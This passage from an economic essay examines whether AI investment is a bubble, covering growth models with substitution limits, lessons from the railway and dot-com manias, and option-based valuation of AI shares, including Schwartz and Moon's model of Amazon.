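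Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, told Axios the figure was "farcical." But market estimates can also be far too low. Axios notes that Amazon's 1997 prospectus described a world book market of $90 billion, and Amazon later sold almost everything.

Landymore also reports Elon Musk's promise that SpaceX will reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue before the end of the decade, which is easier to judge. Rockets and satellite internet would supply some of that revenue. If most of it had to come from AI, SpaceX would need nearly the whole world AI market in the modest scenario, about a fifth in the substantial one, and less than a tenth in the extreme one. The promise is therefore absurd under moderate assumptions about AI and still very ambitious under extreme ones.

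### Why free work does not make output infinite

Sales measure what AI companies might collect. The gain to the economy could be much larger or smaller, and it depends on how well plentiful work can stand in for scarce work. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work, X and Z, and its output Y follows this rule:

1/Y = ½ · (1/X) + ½ · (1/Z)

The elasticity of substitution here is 0.5, which makes X and Z strong complements, so having much more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. At the start, X, Z and Y all equal 1. If AI then makes X free and companies use an unlimited amount of it, 1/X falls to zero, 1/Y falls to ½, and Y rises to 2. If the people and equipment devoted to Z stay the same, output can at most double, however capable the AI becomes.

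Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When s is one half, output is multiplied by 1.35 if σ is 0.3, by 2 if σ is 0.5, by 4 if σ is two thirds, and by almost 30 if σ is 0.83. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models of AI-driven growth usually use values between 0.5 and 0.67, though one influential model allows up to 0.83. These estimates all come from economies without AGI, so they are weak evidence about how companies would rearrange their work if thinking cost almost nothing.

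Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to cognitive labor, which they put at a third of US output. With σ at 0.3, making all of it free would raise output by only 18 percent, but the same percentage of world output is $20 trillion a year. A doubling of output spread over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points to yearly growth, more than doubling the usual US rate. The formula rules out infinite gains but allows very large ones. Sellers of AI may benefit less, since free work brings in no revenue and much of the gain could go to whoever supplies the scarce tasks.

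The limit also depends on Z staying fixed. If all the people and equipment that used to produce X moved to Z and were equally useful there, Z would double and output would quadruple. In practice people move slowly. Korinek and colleagues find that only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who get a new job take one outside the cognitive occupations. Robots could also do part of Z, but somebody has to build them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital will replace human thinking as the bottleneck.

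*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the last bottleneck, and argues that human oversight would hold back the economy even if it made up only 1 percent of the work. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, though, making the other 99 percent free would raise output about sevenfold if σ is 0.3 and a hundredfold if σ is 0.5, and either gain would satisfy most shareholders.

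### Growth models and what they assume

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate by multiplying four numbers. Korinek and colleagues illustrate his method with figures from their substantial scenario, in which labor receives 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of labor tasks, people use it 40 percent of the time, and it cuts costs by 36 percent (0.45 in logarithms). Multiplying 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 gives 0.032, so productivity rises by about 3 percent in total. Acemoglu used smaller inputs and, according to Jones and Tonetti, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points.

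Both estimates could be sound and still have little bearing on premise 2. They concern the tasks that AI might take over within about ten years, and assuming that there are few such tasks leads almost directly to a small estimate. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030, US output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. Faster research adds surprisingly little to this, because it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent. But research cannot improve AI itself in their model, so any self-improvement has to be built into the assumptions about how good and how cheap AI becomes.

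Korinek and Donghyun Suh asked instead whether there is an upper limit to how complex human work can be. In Korinek's summary of their four scenarios, if there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people and growth continues at about 2 percent a year. If there is a limit and AI reaches it within twenty years, growth rises to 18 percent, while wages climb at first and then collapse. If AI reaches it within five years, wages begin to collapse in the third year. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but some tasks always remain for people, so wages collapse and then recover as companies accumulate more capital.

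The 18 percent figure includes robots, which matters to anyone citing it in support of AI shares. Korinek assumes that AGI-powered robots will be able to do any physical work soon after AGI arrives, but Premise 2 covers only cognitive labor, which he gives as an example of the fourth scenario.

The 18 percent is less strange than it looks, because growth can speed up a great deal even if inventions arrive no faster than before. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, include a case with this rule for long-run growth:

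growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − share of income earned by inputs that companies can build)

Today those inputs are mainly machines and buildings, which earn about a third of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by about 1.5 percent. Once machines can do all work, only land and natural resources remain fixed. If these earn 5 percent of income, the same 1 percent improvement in technology produces 20 percent growth, because factories can build the machines that do the work in new factories. Trammell and Korinek find the effect of automating research alone much less certain. AI that improves itself but cannot build or run much in the physical world might therefore leave growth close to where it is now.

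Jones and Tonetti simulate a gradual transition to such a world. In their model, automation produces ideas, and ideas make further automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. This faster version starts from growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it is not a reliable forecast for 2030.

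Jones thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But he expects a delay because growth accelerates only after the vast majority of bottlenecks have gone, as he explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The theory is also unsettled, since Davidson and colleagues have built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). Much of this dispute is about how fast AI will automate work, which the history of earlier machines can't settle.

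William Nordhaus of Yale proposed using ordinary economic statistics to look for early signs that an economy is approaching a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit. If it is, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be growing faster than output, and the owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income. Most of his tests were negative when he published them in 2021. Jones and Tonetti's figures do show capital's share of income rising from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, but most of that period came before modern language models. The tests would also give little warning if AGI arrived suddenly, because the statistics would change only after AI was doing a great deal of the work.

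### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, argue against expecting a sudden break. They call AI a normal technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They argue that developers have to turn new methods into useful products and organizations then have to change how they work, and that both steps take time however fast the models improve. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and routines to suit the motors. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, rules and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, because a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. They expect people to spend more of their time directing and supervising AI.

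Adoption figures support them so far. Korinek and colleagues report that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of labor tasks, but that people used it on those tasks only about a tenth of the time, so it took part in about 1.4 percent of all labor.

Results from 2026 weaken the argument about benchmarks more than the argument about adoption. METR's longest tasks now take a skilled person more than three working days, which makes them much closer to a job than an exam is. Claude's fast-growing share of Anthropic's research suggests that an organization can also change its habits in months. But Anthropic's staff build the tool themselves and don't need a regulator's permission to use it on their own code. Hospitals and courts are in a very different position. METR also found models useless at designing new evaluations, which fits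 Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will keep the work that requires judgment.

A better reply is that companies may need to reorganize less for AI than they did for electricity. An AI agent can use a company's existing software, documents and email, much as a new employee does. Korinek still expects delays, because much of the knowledge a job requires is not written down and customers may distrust machines. He thinks competition will shorten these delays, so that consulting firms adopt AI sooner than government offices.

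Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace even if AI eventually does most cognitive work. A slow pace would matter a great deal to investors, because a payoff that arrives many years later is worth much less today.

### What productivity figures can tell so far

Researchers have found little effect of AI on the wider economy. In *AI's productivity gains are years away*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab saw no significant change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Between early 2023 and early 2026, profit margins rose from about 15 to 25 percent at the seven largest technology companies but stayed at around 10 percent at the other companies in the S&P 500. If AI were already saving its business customers a great deal of money, their margins would probably have risen, unless competition had forced them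 to pass the savings on.

But even a very promising technology would have had little visible effect by now. Putting Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 into Acemoglu's multiplication gives 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35, or about 0.003. AI should so far have raised US productivity by roughly 0.3 percent, which is easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

Adopting AI can lower measured productivity at first, because companies pay for new systems and reorganize their work before they see any benefit. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) asks whether the US economy is now on the downward part of that curve. It also distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting rise in its growth rate, and notes that current estimates cover both. A lasting rise in profit growth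 adds far more to a share's value than a single jump in profits of a few percent.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak figures in 2026, but optimists could use it to excuse weak figures in any year. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios make that harder. They hardly differ before the end of 2027, but by the start of 2030 the US economy is growing by 2.4 percent a year in the modest scenario, 5.4 percent in the substantial one and 15.4 percent in the extreme one. If growth is still near 2 percent by then, shareholders who paid prices that assumed the extreme scenario will at least have to wait longer for their returns.

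## What past manias can still teach about an unprecedented technology

The third premise is right that no earlier technology could automate its own development or most cognitive labor. But it doesn't follow that past manias can't help predict how this boom will end. Doctors who meet a new virus can predict a lot about its spread once they know it travels through the air, because they have seen other airborne viruses. Similarly, the railway mania can be informative, even though AI is very different from railways, if some mechanism that ruined investors in the 1840s is at work again. Most of these mechanisms involve investors, builders and lenders more than the technology itself.

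*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) calls the analogy with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous" because AI has a different supply chain and earns money differently. People usually draw five lessons from past manias: high valuations precede low returns, companies build capacity before customers want it, most entrants fail, borrowed money turns a disappointment into a crash, and the crash can come before the technology pays off. Premise 3 is a reason to discard any of these lessons only if self-improvement or mass automation would break the mechanism behind it.

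### The mechanisms behind the five lessons

High valuations precede low returns because investors who pay more for the same profits earn less. A common measure of the whole market's valuation is share prices divided by average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. For US shares this ratio has averaged 17.6 since 1880. It reached 32.6 in 1929, 43.5 in early 2000 and 40 in January 2026, according to *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), an essay from the investment firm GMO. Edward Chancellor, a historian of speculation, wrote the essay's historical half. In January 2000 GMO assumed that valuations and profit margins would return to their averages, and forecast that US shares would lose 1.9 percent a year after inflation over the next decade, but they lost 3.5 percent a year.

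AI could break this mechanism, because such forecasts assume ordinary growth in profits. If the ratio fell from 40 to 17.6 over ten years, the average profits used to calculate it would have to grow by about 8.6 percent a year just to keep share prices level. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the US economy is growing by 15.4 percent a year at the start of 2030, which would be enough if profits kept pace with output. The 5.4 percent growth in their substantial scenario would be too slow. Today's valuations therefore give reason to expect low returns unless a strong version of premise 2 comes true.

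Other measures look less alarming. INSEAD's *Are We in an AI Bubble?* puts the Nasdaq-100 at just over 33 times the past year's profits, compared with around 60 in March 2000. But Chancellor points out that a building boom inflates profits for a while, because equipment sellers report their profit at once and buyers spread the cost over years. Suppose a chip maker sells chips for $10 billion that cost it $3 billion to make, and the buyer writes them off evenly over five years. In the first year, the seller's profits rise by $7 billion and the buyer's fall by $2 billion, so their combined profits rise by $5 billion even if no customer has yet paid for any AI.

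The railway mania is also the classic case of building before there is demand. British railway investment peaked at around 7 percent of national income. A contemporary calculated that passenger traffic and revenue would have to grow at least fivefold in five years for the newly authorized lines to earn the 10 percent that investors expected. By the end of the mania, three lines ran between London and Peterborough. In 2000, telecoms companies justified their spending on cables by saying that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, when it actually doubled every year. A company that planned two years ahead on the false figure would have expected about forty times the real traffic.

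Cables and data centers take a long time to build, so companies must guess future demand. Each also builds for the market share it hopes to win, and those hopes add up to more than the whole market. Chancellor reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considers spending too little far more dangerous than spending too much. He may well be right about Google, but if all its rivals reason the same way, together they will build too much. Belief in AGI strengthens the incentive to overbuild because it makes the reward for getting there first look larger.

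Demand may catch up with capacity sooner for AI than it did for the railways, but the owners of the capacity also have less time to wait. Oral (2026) reports in *Yapay zekâda balon riski 10 üzerinden 8’e dayandı* that Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, compares more than $1 trillion of yearly AI spending with about $200 billion of revenue. Revenue would have to grow fivefold to match one year's spending. The railways needed the same multiple, though AI revenue has been growing much faster than railway traffic did. In January, Chancellor put the whole industry's revenue for the year at less than $50 billion. Chancellor and Sharma probably count different things, but OpenAI alone now takes in about as much as Chancellor estimated for the industry. But a railway could stay useful for decades while traffic grew, whereas chips stay useful for the most advanced work for only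 about three years, as Thornhill notes.

Most entrants fail because, at first, nobody knows which kind of business will make money. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* describes how, in the early days of radio, department stores broadcast programs to attract shoppers, while the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) did so to sell radio sets. Once it is clear which businesses make money, companies that guessed wrong close, and price wars put many of the others out of business. Entrepreneurs founded thousands of car companies in the 1890s, and even Henry Ford succeeded only at his third attempt. Sharma expects most of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups to fail too, according to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese account of his October essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

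Self-improving AI would probably make this shakeout harsher. If one laboratory's AI improved itself much faster than the others', its rivals would soon have little worth selling. If they all improved at a similar pace, customers could choose the cheapest. AI that writes software also makes it easy to copy a start-up's product. An investor in a single AI company therefore has to be right about the company as well as about AI.

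Debt makes a disappointment worse because borrowers still have to pay on time when the technology is late. In the 1840s, buyers of new railway shares paid only a tenth of the price at first and owed the rest. With £100, someone could hold £1,000 of shares, so a 10 percent fall wiped out the money they had put in, and they still owed £900. If many such buyers sold at once to raise cash, they would push prices down further. Premises 1 and 2 don't change this. Every borrower might be able to repay if AGI arrived on schedule, but many could go bankrupt if it came two years late.

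Companies issued $625 billion of debt tied to AI and data centers in 2025, up from $166 billion in 2023, according to Reuters figures that Chancellor cites. *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI* (Preda, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, owes about $50 billion and is losing money. Sharma thinks the most likely trigger for a crash is a rise in long-term interest rates, which would make such borrowing hard to continue. Rates could rise for reasons unrelated to how well AI works.

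The last lesson is that investors can be right about a technology and still lose nearly everything. An RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that, allowing for dividends, it did not get back to its 1929 price until the 1960s, when RCA made most of its money from television. Yet radio had done more or less what its admirers predicted. A share price depends on what investors believe today, and a fairly small piece of news can change those beliefs. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Goldfarb gives the example of the 1999 Christmas season, when investors saw how hard it was for internet shops to deliver goods. Online shopping still had just as good a future as before.

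Share prices might even fall because the technology succeeds. In a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, which Wang and Chen cite, a new technology is at first too small for its failure to hurt the whole economy. As it spreads, its risks affect everyone, so investors demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. Prices rise and then fall, although nobody has made a mistake. This pattern mostly disappears if companies can adopt the technology whenever they like instead of on a fixed date.

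Fast self-improvement could make this last lesson inapplicable. If AI began to pay off on a huge scale within a year or so, there would be little time for a crash to come first. But RCA's shares took about three years to fall from peak to bottom, and the Nasdaq took two and a half after March 2000, so a payoff in 2030 would leave plenty of time for a crash. A crash could also delay the payoff. Laboratories have been improving their models partly by buying more chips with investors' money, and if investors stopped providing it, progress would probably slow.

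### What usually follows a steep rise

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance and has challenged his colleagues to try. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, searched US share prices since 1928 for every industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them prices fell by 40 percent or more at some point in the next two years. Across all industries and two-year periods, the chance of such a fall is 14 percent.

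Yet the average return over the two years after those 40 rises was zero, the same as the market's. The industries that crashed lost 42 percent and the others gained 46 percent. A steep rise and a high risk of a crash therefore do not by themselves show that a price is too high. Results were worse after the steepest rises.

| Minimum two-year rise, in total and relative to the market | Cases | Crashed | Gained another 40% over two years, above the safe interest rate | Average two-year return relative to the market |
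|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% |

The negative returns in the last two rows rest on so few cases that they could be due to chance. The cases also overlap, as the dot-com boom alone accounts for four of the 40. The crash rate is better supported, because Greenwood and colleagues also found 107 similar rises in 31 other countries, and 53 of those ended in crashes.

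Among the US industries, fast sales growth did not help to predict which would crash, although it helped somewhat abroad. This is awkward for anyone who defends AI shares by pointing to the laboratories' revenue. Better warning signs were rising volatility, accelerating prices, a lot of newly issued shares, and larger gains among younger companies. But these signs are of limited use for timing. Before the 21 crashes, prices rose another 30 percent on average, so an investor who sold at once missed a large gain. Drawing on a newer study by Greenwood and Christian Stolborg, Klement concludes in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* that even someone certain of a bubble shouldn't expect a crash soon.

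In January, Greenwood applied his own warning signs to AI in *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026) and called it an "early bubble". Shares were expensive but less so than at past peaks, and prices were not accelerating much. AI companies were still raising most of their money privately, but Anthropic has since held the largest flotation on record, so newly issued shares are now clearly among the warning signs. Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, said "not yet" in January but now sees a 70 percent chance that AI is already in a bubble, according to *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One sign he cites is that well-informed investors are getting out of stocks.

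### Inventions that had no bubble

Grantham states as a rule of history that great innovations lead to great bubbles. Histories of manias can't test that rule, because they leave out inventions that didn't lead to one. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore started from a list of 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not anyone had speculated on them. Several, including polyester and the laser, had no boom and bust, so important inventions don't always lead to manias.

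Goldfarb and Kirsch identified four conditions that made a bubble more likely. These were uncertainty about who would profit from an invention, companies whose fortunes depended almost entirely on it, a good story that led investors to share the same beliefs, and many inexperienced investors. They then tested these conditions on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet.

Their most telling example is electric street lighting, which the American inventor Charles Brush demonstrated in Cleveland in 1879. A few wealthy locals financed his company, and its shares rarely changed hands. In London, investors in the same system could trade on an exchange that listed small companies and let buyers wait up to two weeks before paying. A speculative boom in electric companies followed in the spring of 1882, and in May shares in the British Brush company lost £600,000 of their value in three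 days. The lamps were the same in both cities, so the technology can't explain the difference. Two cities are weak evidence, but they suggest that even if we knew everything AI can do, we could not tell whether a mania would form around it.

AI now meets three of the four conditions, and probably the fourth. Nobody knows whether laboratories, chip makers or their customers will keep the profits, Anthropic's listing lets the public buy shares in a company that does little except AI, and AI's promise makes a compelling story. The fourth condition is probably met because, according to Chancellor, small investors trade more than they used to. Self-improvement would add to the uncertainty and make the story more compelling.

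Part of Goldfarb and Kirsch's result is true by definition, because they call a boom and bust a bubble only if it came with many novices and a clear story, and then list novices and stories among the causes of bubbles. They avoid this problem when they compare inventions that had a boom and bust with inventions that didn't.

### True stories about new technologies

The best-known sceptics believe in the technology. Grantham thinks AI may be the most visibly impressive innovation in a century. But he argues that earlier manias also had true stories about things that had never existed before, an argument Chancellor develops. Railways, for example, let people travel faster than a horse for the first time. During the first railway mania, in 1836–37, a newspaper wrote that the real madmen were those who opposed railways. Railway shares fell by half soon afterward, although the newspaper was right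 about railways in the long run.

Sharma takes a similar view. He counts AI among the most transformative technologies of the past century and notes that it spread faster than steam or electricity, which had to wait decades for railways and power grids. But he sees four excesses at once, in prices, ownership, investment and debt, and in September he put the risk of a bubble at 7 to 8 out of 10. He also argues that the US government's deficit, at more than 6 percent of the economy, supports over half of corporate profits. His argument, like Grantham's, does not depend on AI failing, so more evidence for premises 1 and 2 would not be enough to answer it. Huxiu reports that Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, warned in early October that AI was in a typical bubble close to bursting.

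GMO's historical evidence has limits. GMO defines a bubble as any price that rises two standard deviations above its long-term trend, and it has studied more than 300 of them. Nearly all returned to trend, with a few exceptions, including oil after 1970 and the stock markets of developing countries such as India. Because this method compares prices with past prices rather than fundamental value, it would at first label even a price rise that correctly reflected a transformation as a bubble. The exceptions had identifiable causes, since oil is finite and India's economy was becoming more capitalist. Counting past bubbles can't show whether AI has a comparable cause that would make it another exception.

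The defenders' best argument is that the historical samples contain nothing comparable to self-improving AI. None of Goldfarb and Kirsch's 88 technologies could do research on its own successor, so we can learn very little from them about one that can. The 40 steep rises also lack a comparable case. The best of them, in computer software after 1978, gained another 128 percent in two years, far less than AGI might bring. Without a single transformative outcome in the sample, we can't use it to estimate how likely such an outcome is or how much it would pay.

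But being unprecedented can also count against an investment. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* points out that railways, cars and the internet already worked when people speculated on them, whereas investors in AGI are paying for an experiment. That criticism is fair for the part of the price that only AGI could justify, but too harsh on today's models, which people already pay tens of billions of dollars a year to use.

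The defenders' argument also lowers the estimated risk of a crash less than they might hope. Suppose AI shares have risen enough to join the 40 cases, and there is a one-in-four chance that AI is a true exception whose shares will not crash. The overall chance of a crash is then 0.75 × 53 percent, or about 40 percent, which is still almost three times the usual rate. To bring it down to the usual 14 percent, a defender would have to be about 74 percent sure that AI is an exception. Sceptics therefore win the argument about crashes, because the mere possibility that AI is different is not enough to dismiss the record.

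The same possibility matters much more for the price, because a large enough payoff could make today's prices fair despite a 40 percent risk of a crash. Defenders are right that past manias can't rule out such a payoff, but they need other evidence to show how likely and how large it is.

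## AI shares as options on transformative AI

Premise 4 treats an AI share as an option on transformative AI. An option gives its holder a right she doesn't have to use, so she can gain if things go well and can lose no more than she paid. The simplest kind is the right to buy a particular share for $100 a year from now. If the share is trading at $110 then, she can buy it for $10 less than the market price. If it is trading at $90, she lets the option lapse and loses only what she paid for it.

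An option is worth more when the future share price is harder to predict. Take the right to buy a share for $100 at the end of the year. If the share is equally likely to end the year at $90 or $110, the option pays either nothing or $10, which is $5 on average. If the share is equally likely to end at $50 or $150, the option pays nothing or $50, which is $25 on average. The share's average price is $100 in both cases, but the wider spread makes the option more valuable because the holder gains more if the price rises and can still choose not to buy if it falls.

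### The right to expand

Companies have similar rights when they can try something on a small scale before committing to it. Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" for these rights in 1977, according to *Real Options Analysis*. The right to expand if a technology works is a growth option. Suppose a new technology has a one-in-five chance of working. Introducing it across a company costs $100 million and brings in $300 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Going ahead at once loses $40 million on average. But if the company can first find out whether the technology works through a $10 million trial, and expands only if it does, it gains $30 million on average. If the chance were only one in ten but success brought in $600 million, the average gain would rise to $40 million.

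*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) applies the same logic to a whole economy. In its model, adopting a new technology everywhere as soon as it appears is a mistake, but starting to experiment with it always makes sense. If experiments cost money, the most uncertain technologies would be the best to try, other things being equal.

A growth option has value only if the company learns the result before it pays for the expansion. *Strategy And Shareholder Value Creation* (Amram and Kulatilaka, 2000) used the online grocer Webvan to illustrate how real options apply to internet companies. Webvan built expensive automated warehouses in several cities before it had shown that even one could make money, and it went bankrupt in July 2001. It gave up its growth option by expanding too early. AI laboratories are under pressure to do the same, because a laboratory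 that waits for proof that its next model will pay for itself may lose the market to a rival. They therefore order chips before they have that proof, and each long contract for computing power obliges them to pay for an expansion that had been optional.

### Which AI assets resemble options

People who call the AI boom an option are often thinking of shares, but investors have also put money into buildings and loans, which work differently.

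| Asset | Most the owner can lose | Gain if AI transforms the economy | Right to stop partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in an AI laboratory | The price paid | No fixed limit | Only by selling at the market price |
| Venture stake paid in stages | The stages paid so far | No fixed limit | Yes, before each new stage |
| Finished data center | Nearly all of its cost | What its fixed capacity can earn | None for money already spent |
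| Ordinary loan | The amount lent | The agreed interest | Usually none once the money is paid out |
| Convertible loan | The amount lent | The rise in the shares | Usually none once the money is paid out |

Limited liability makes a share resemble an option. If a company fails, its shareholders lose the same amount whether it fell just short of surviving or far short. Buyers of partly paid railway shares in the 1840s lacked this protection, and people who buy AI shares with borrowed money lack it too.

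Limited liability can make a share more valuable without making the company more valuable. Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 next year. If its assets will certainly be worth $100, the lenders get $80 and the shareholders $20. If the assets are equally likely to be worth $50 or $150, the lenders get $50 or $80, which averages $65, and the shareholders get nothing or $70, which averages $35. The total is still $100, but the added risk has moved $15 from the lenders to the shareholders. Lenders to an AI company therefore have good reason to worry about uncertainty that benefits its shareholders. Uncertainty makes the whole company more valuable only if the company has real growth options, such as the right to expand after a success and stop after a failure.

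A venture investor who agrees to pay in stages comes closest to having such a right. If the early results disappoint, she can keep the money meant for later stages. Someone who owns shares can only sell them, and the price has usually fallen by the time the bad news is public. Refusing to fund the next stage also stops the spending, while selling shares only passes the loss to another investor.

Before construction, the owner of a site with a power connection has a valuable growth option, because he can wait to see how demand develops. Once he has built the data center, the cost is sunk, and he can only choose whether to run it, rent it out or close it. His gain is also limited, because a boom can raise the rent on his chips but can't give him more of them. Advanced AI may arrive only after today's chips have worn out or become outdated.

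Convertible loans combine an ordinary loan with an option-like right to exchange it for shares. Thornhill reports that some fund managers are watching bitcoin miners such as Cipher Mining and Terawulf, which are moving into AI computing and paying for it largely with debt and convertible notes. Amazon also used convertible debt in the 1990s, when it was losing money. Its $1.25 billion convertible loan paid 4.75 percent interest, and lenders could exchange it for 16 million shares at about $78 each, close to the market price at the end of 1999.

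### How uncertainty raises a valuation

Uncertainty can raise the value of a share even if the company has no debt and makes no decisions at all. The reason is convexity, the property that good surprises raise a value by more than equally large bad surprises lower it. It follows from the earlier formula for steady growth, written here as the ratio of a share's price P to next year's dividend D:

P/D = 1/(r − g)

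With the discount rate r at 8 percent and growth g at 4 percent, the share is worth 25 times its dividend. Now suppose investors don't know g but still expect 4 percent on average.

| Possible growth rates, equally likely | P/D if growth is slow | P/D if growth is fast | Average P/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for certain | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3% or 5% | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| 2% or 6% | 17 | 50 | 33 |
| 1% or 7% | 14 | 100 | 57 |
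| 0.1% or 7.9% | 13 | 1,000 | 506 |

With growth of either 1 or 7 percent, the average ratio is more than double the original 25, even though expected growth is unchanged, because the fast case adds 75 and the slow case subtracts only 11. *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds* (Beltratti and Bezzecchi, 2026) makes this kind of argument for AI shares. It argues that radical innovation widens the range of possible futures and so raises the value of a share as an option on them.

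The ratio of 57 depends heavily on the assumptions. If r is 9 percent instead of 8, it falls by 45 percent to 31, while the ratio for certain growth falls only from 25 to 20. The price also depends on the odds of fast growth. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share that pays $1, with a discount rate of 10 percent and growth of either 1 or 9 percent. At even odds, the share is worth $55.56. If the chance of fast growth falls to 40 percent, it is worth $46.67, or 16 percent less. This sensitivity to modest changes of opinion may help to explain how Anthropic's market value could vary by almost $700 billion in less than two weeks.

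As g approaches r, the formula stops making sense. At 7.9 percent growth the share is worth 1,000 times its dividend, at 8 percent the formula divides by zero, and above 8 percent it gives a negative price. This happens because the formula assumes that fast growth lasts forever. Even in the 7 percent case, 63 percent of the share's value comes from dividends more than fifty years away. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year, a company that keeps growing by 7 percent becomes a hundred times larger relative to the economy in about 160 years.

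If growth is instead 1 or 7 percent for twenty years and 4 percent after that, the average ratio is only about 27, compared with 25 under certainty. Nearly all of the jump to 57 therefore came from uncertainty about growth after the first twenty years. Ordinary uncertainty about the next two decades adds little, so the option argument for AI needs a favorable scenario with growth far above 7 percent.

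Transformative AI might provide a temporary burst of rapid growth. If dividends grew by 15 percent a year for ten years, roughly the pace of the economy in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and by 4 percent after that, the share would be worth 59 times its dividend. The formula for permanent growth doesn't work at 15 percent, so this figure comes from adding up the dividends year by year. The argument therefore has to establish that AI would produce a burst of profits so large that it would matter even if it lasted only a decade. The calculation also assumes that the discount rate would stay at 8 percent in such an economy.

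### Pricing Amazon as an option in 2000

Investors used the same argument about the internet. In 1999 the fund manager Bill Miller defended his investment in Amazon by saying that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff."

Schwartz and Moon (2000), in *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies*, tested this argument with a model of Amazon. The company's sales were growing by 11 percent a quarter, and Schwartz and Moon assumed that this rate would drift toward 1.5 percent, with large random changes along the way. They set costs at 94 percent of each extra dollar of sales, plus $75 million a quarter in fixed expenses. These costs were lower than Amazon's actual costs, at which it would never have made a profit. In the model, if the company ran out of cash, it went bankrupt and its shares became worthless. Schwartz and Moon simulated 25 years of Amazon's future 100,000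 times and averaged the discounted results.

Amazon went bankrupt in 27.9 percent of the simulations but was worth about $5.5 billion on average. Raising the uncertainty about growth by a tenth added about 15 percent to that value, partly because very fast growth brings in a lot of money, while very slow growth can't push a share's value below zero. Profit margins mattered just as much, since lowering the margin from 6 to 5 percent of sales cut the value by about a fifth.

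After allowing for Amazon's debts and its employees' stock options, the model valued a share at $12.42. Even with the option value included, this was only about a sixth of the market price at the end of 1999, which was $76.125. Schwartz and Moon could match the market price by raising the profit margin from 6 to 30 percent. They could also match it by assuming much more uncertainty, but then the possible sales figures became unrealistic and the shares would have been almost twice as volatile as they actually were. The paper concludes that high prices for internet shares could be rational if growth was fast and uncertain enough, and people sometimes cite it as a defense of those prices. But its best estimate for Amazon was that the shares were far too expensive unless the company became much more profitable.

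Amazon's shares fell to about $6 in the autumn of 2001, more than 90 percent below their price at the end of 1999. For two years Miller's argument looked terrible. But Amazon survived, and by the end of 2025 a share bought at the market price of $76 was worth more than fifty times as much. That doesn't make $12.42 a bad estimate, because an average over many possible futures has to include those in which Amazon went bankrupt, as Webvan did.

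### The argument that Nasdaq prices were fair
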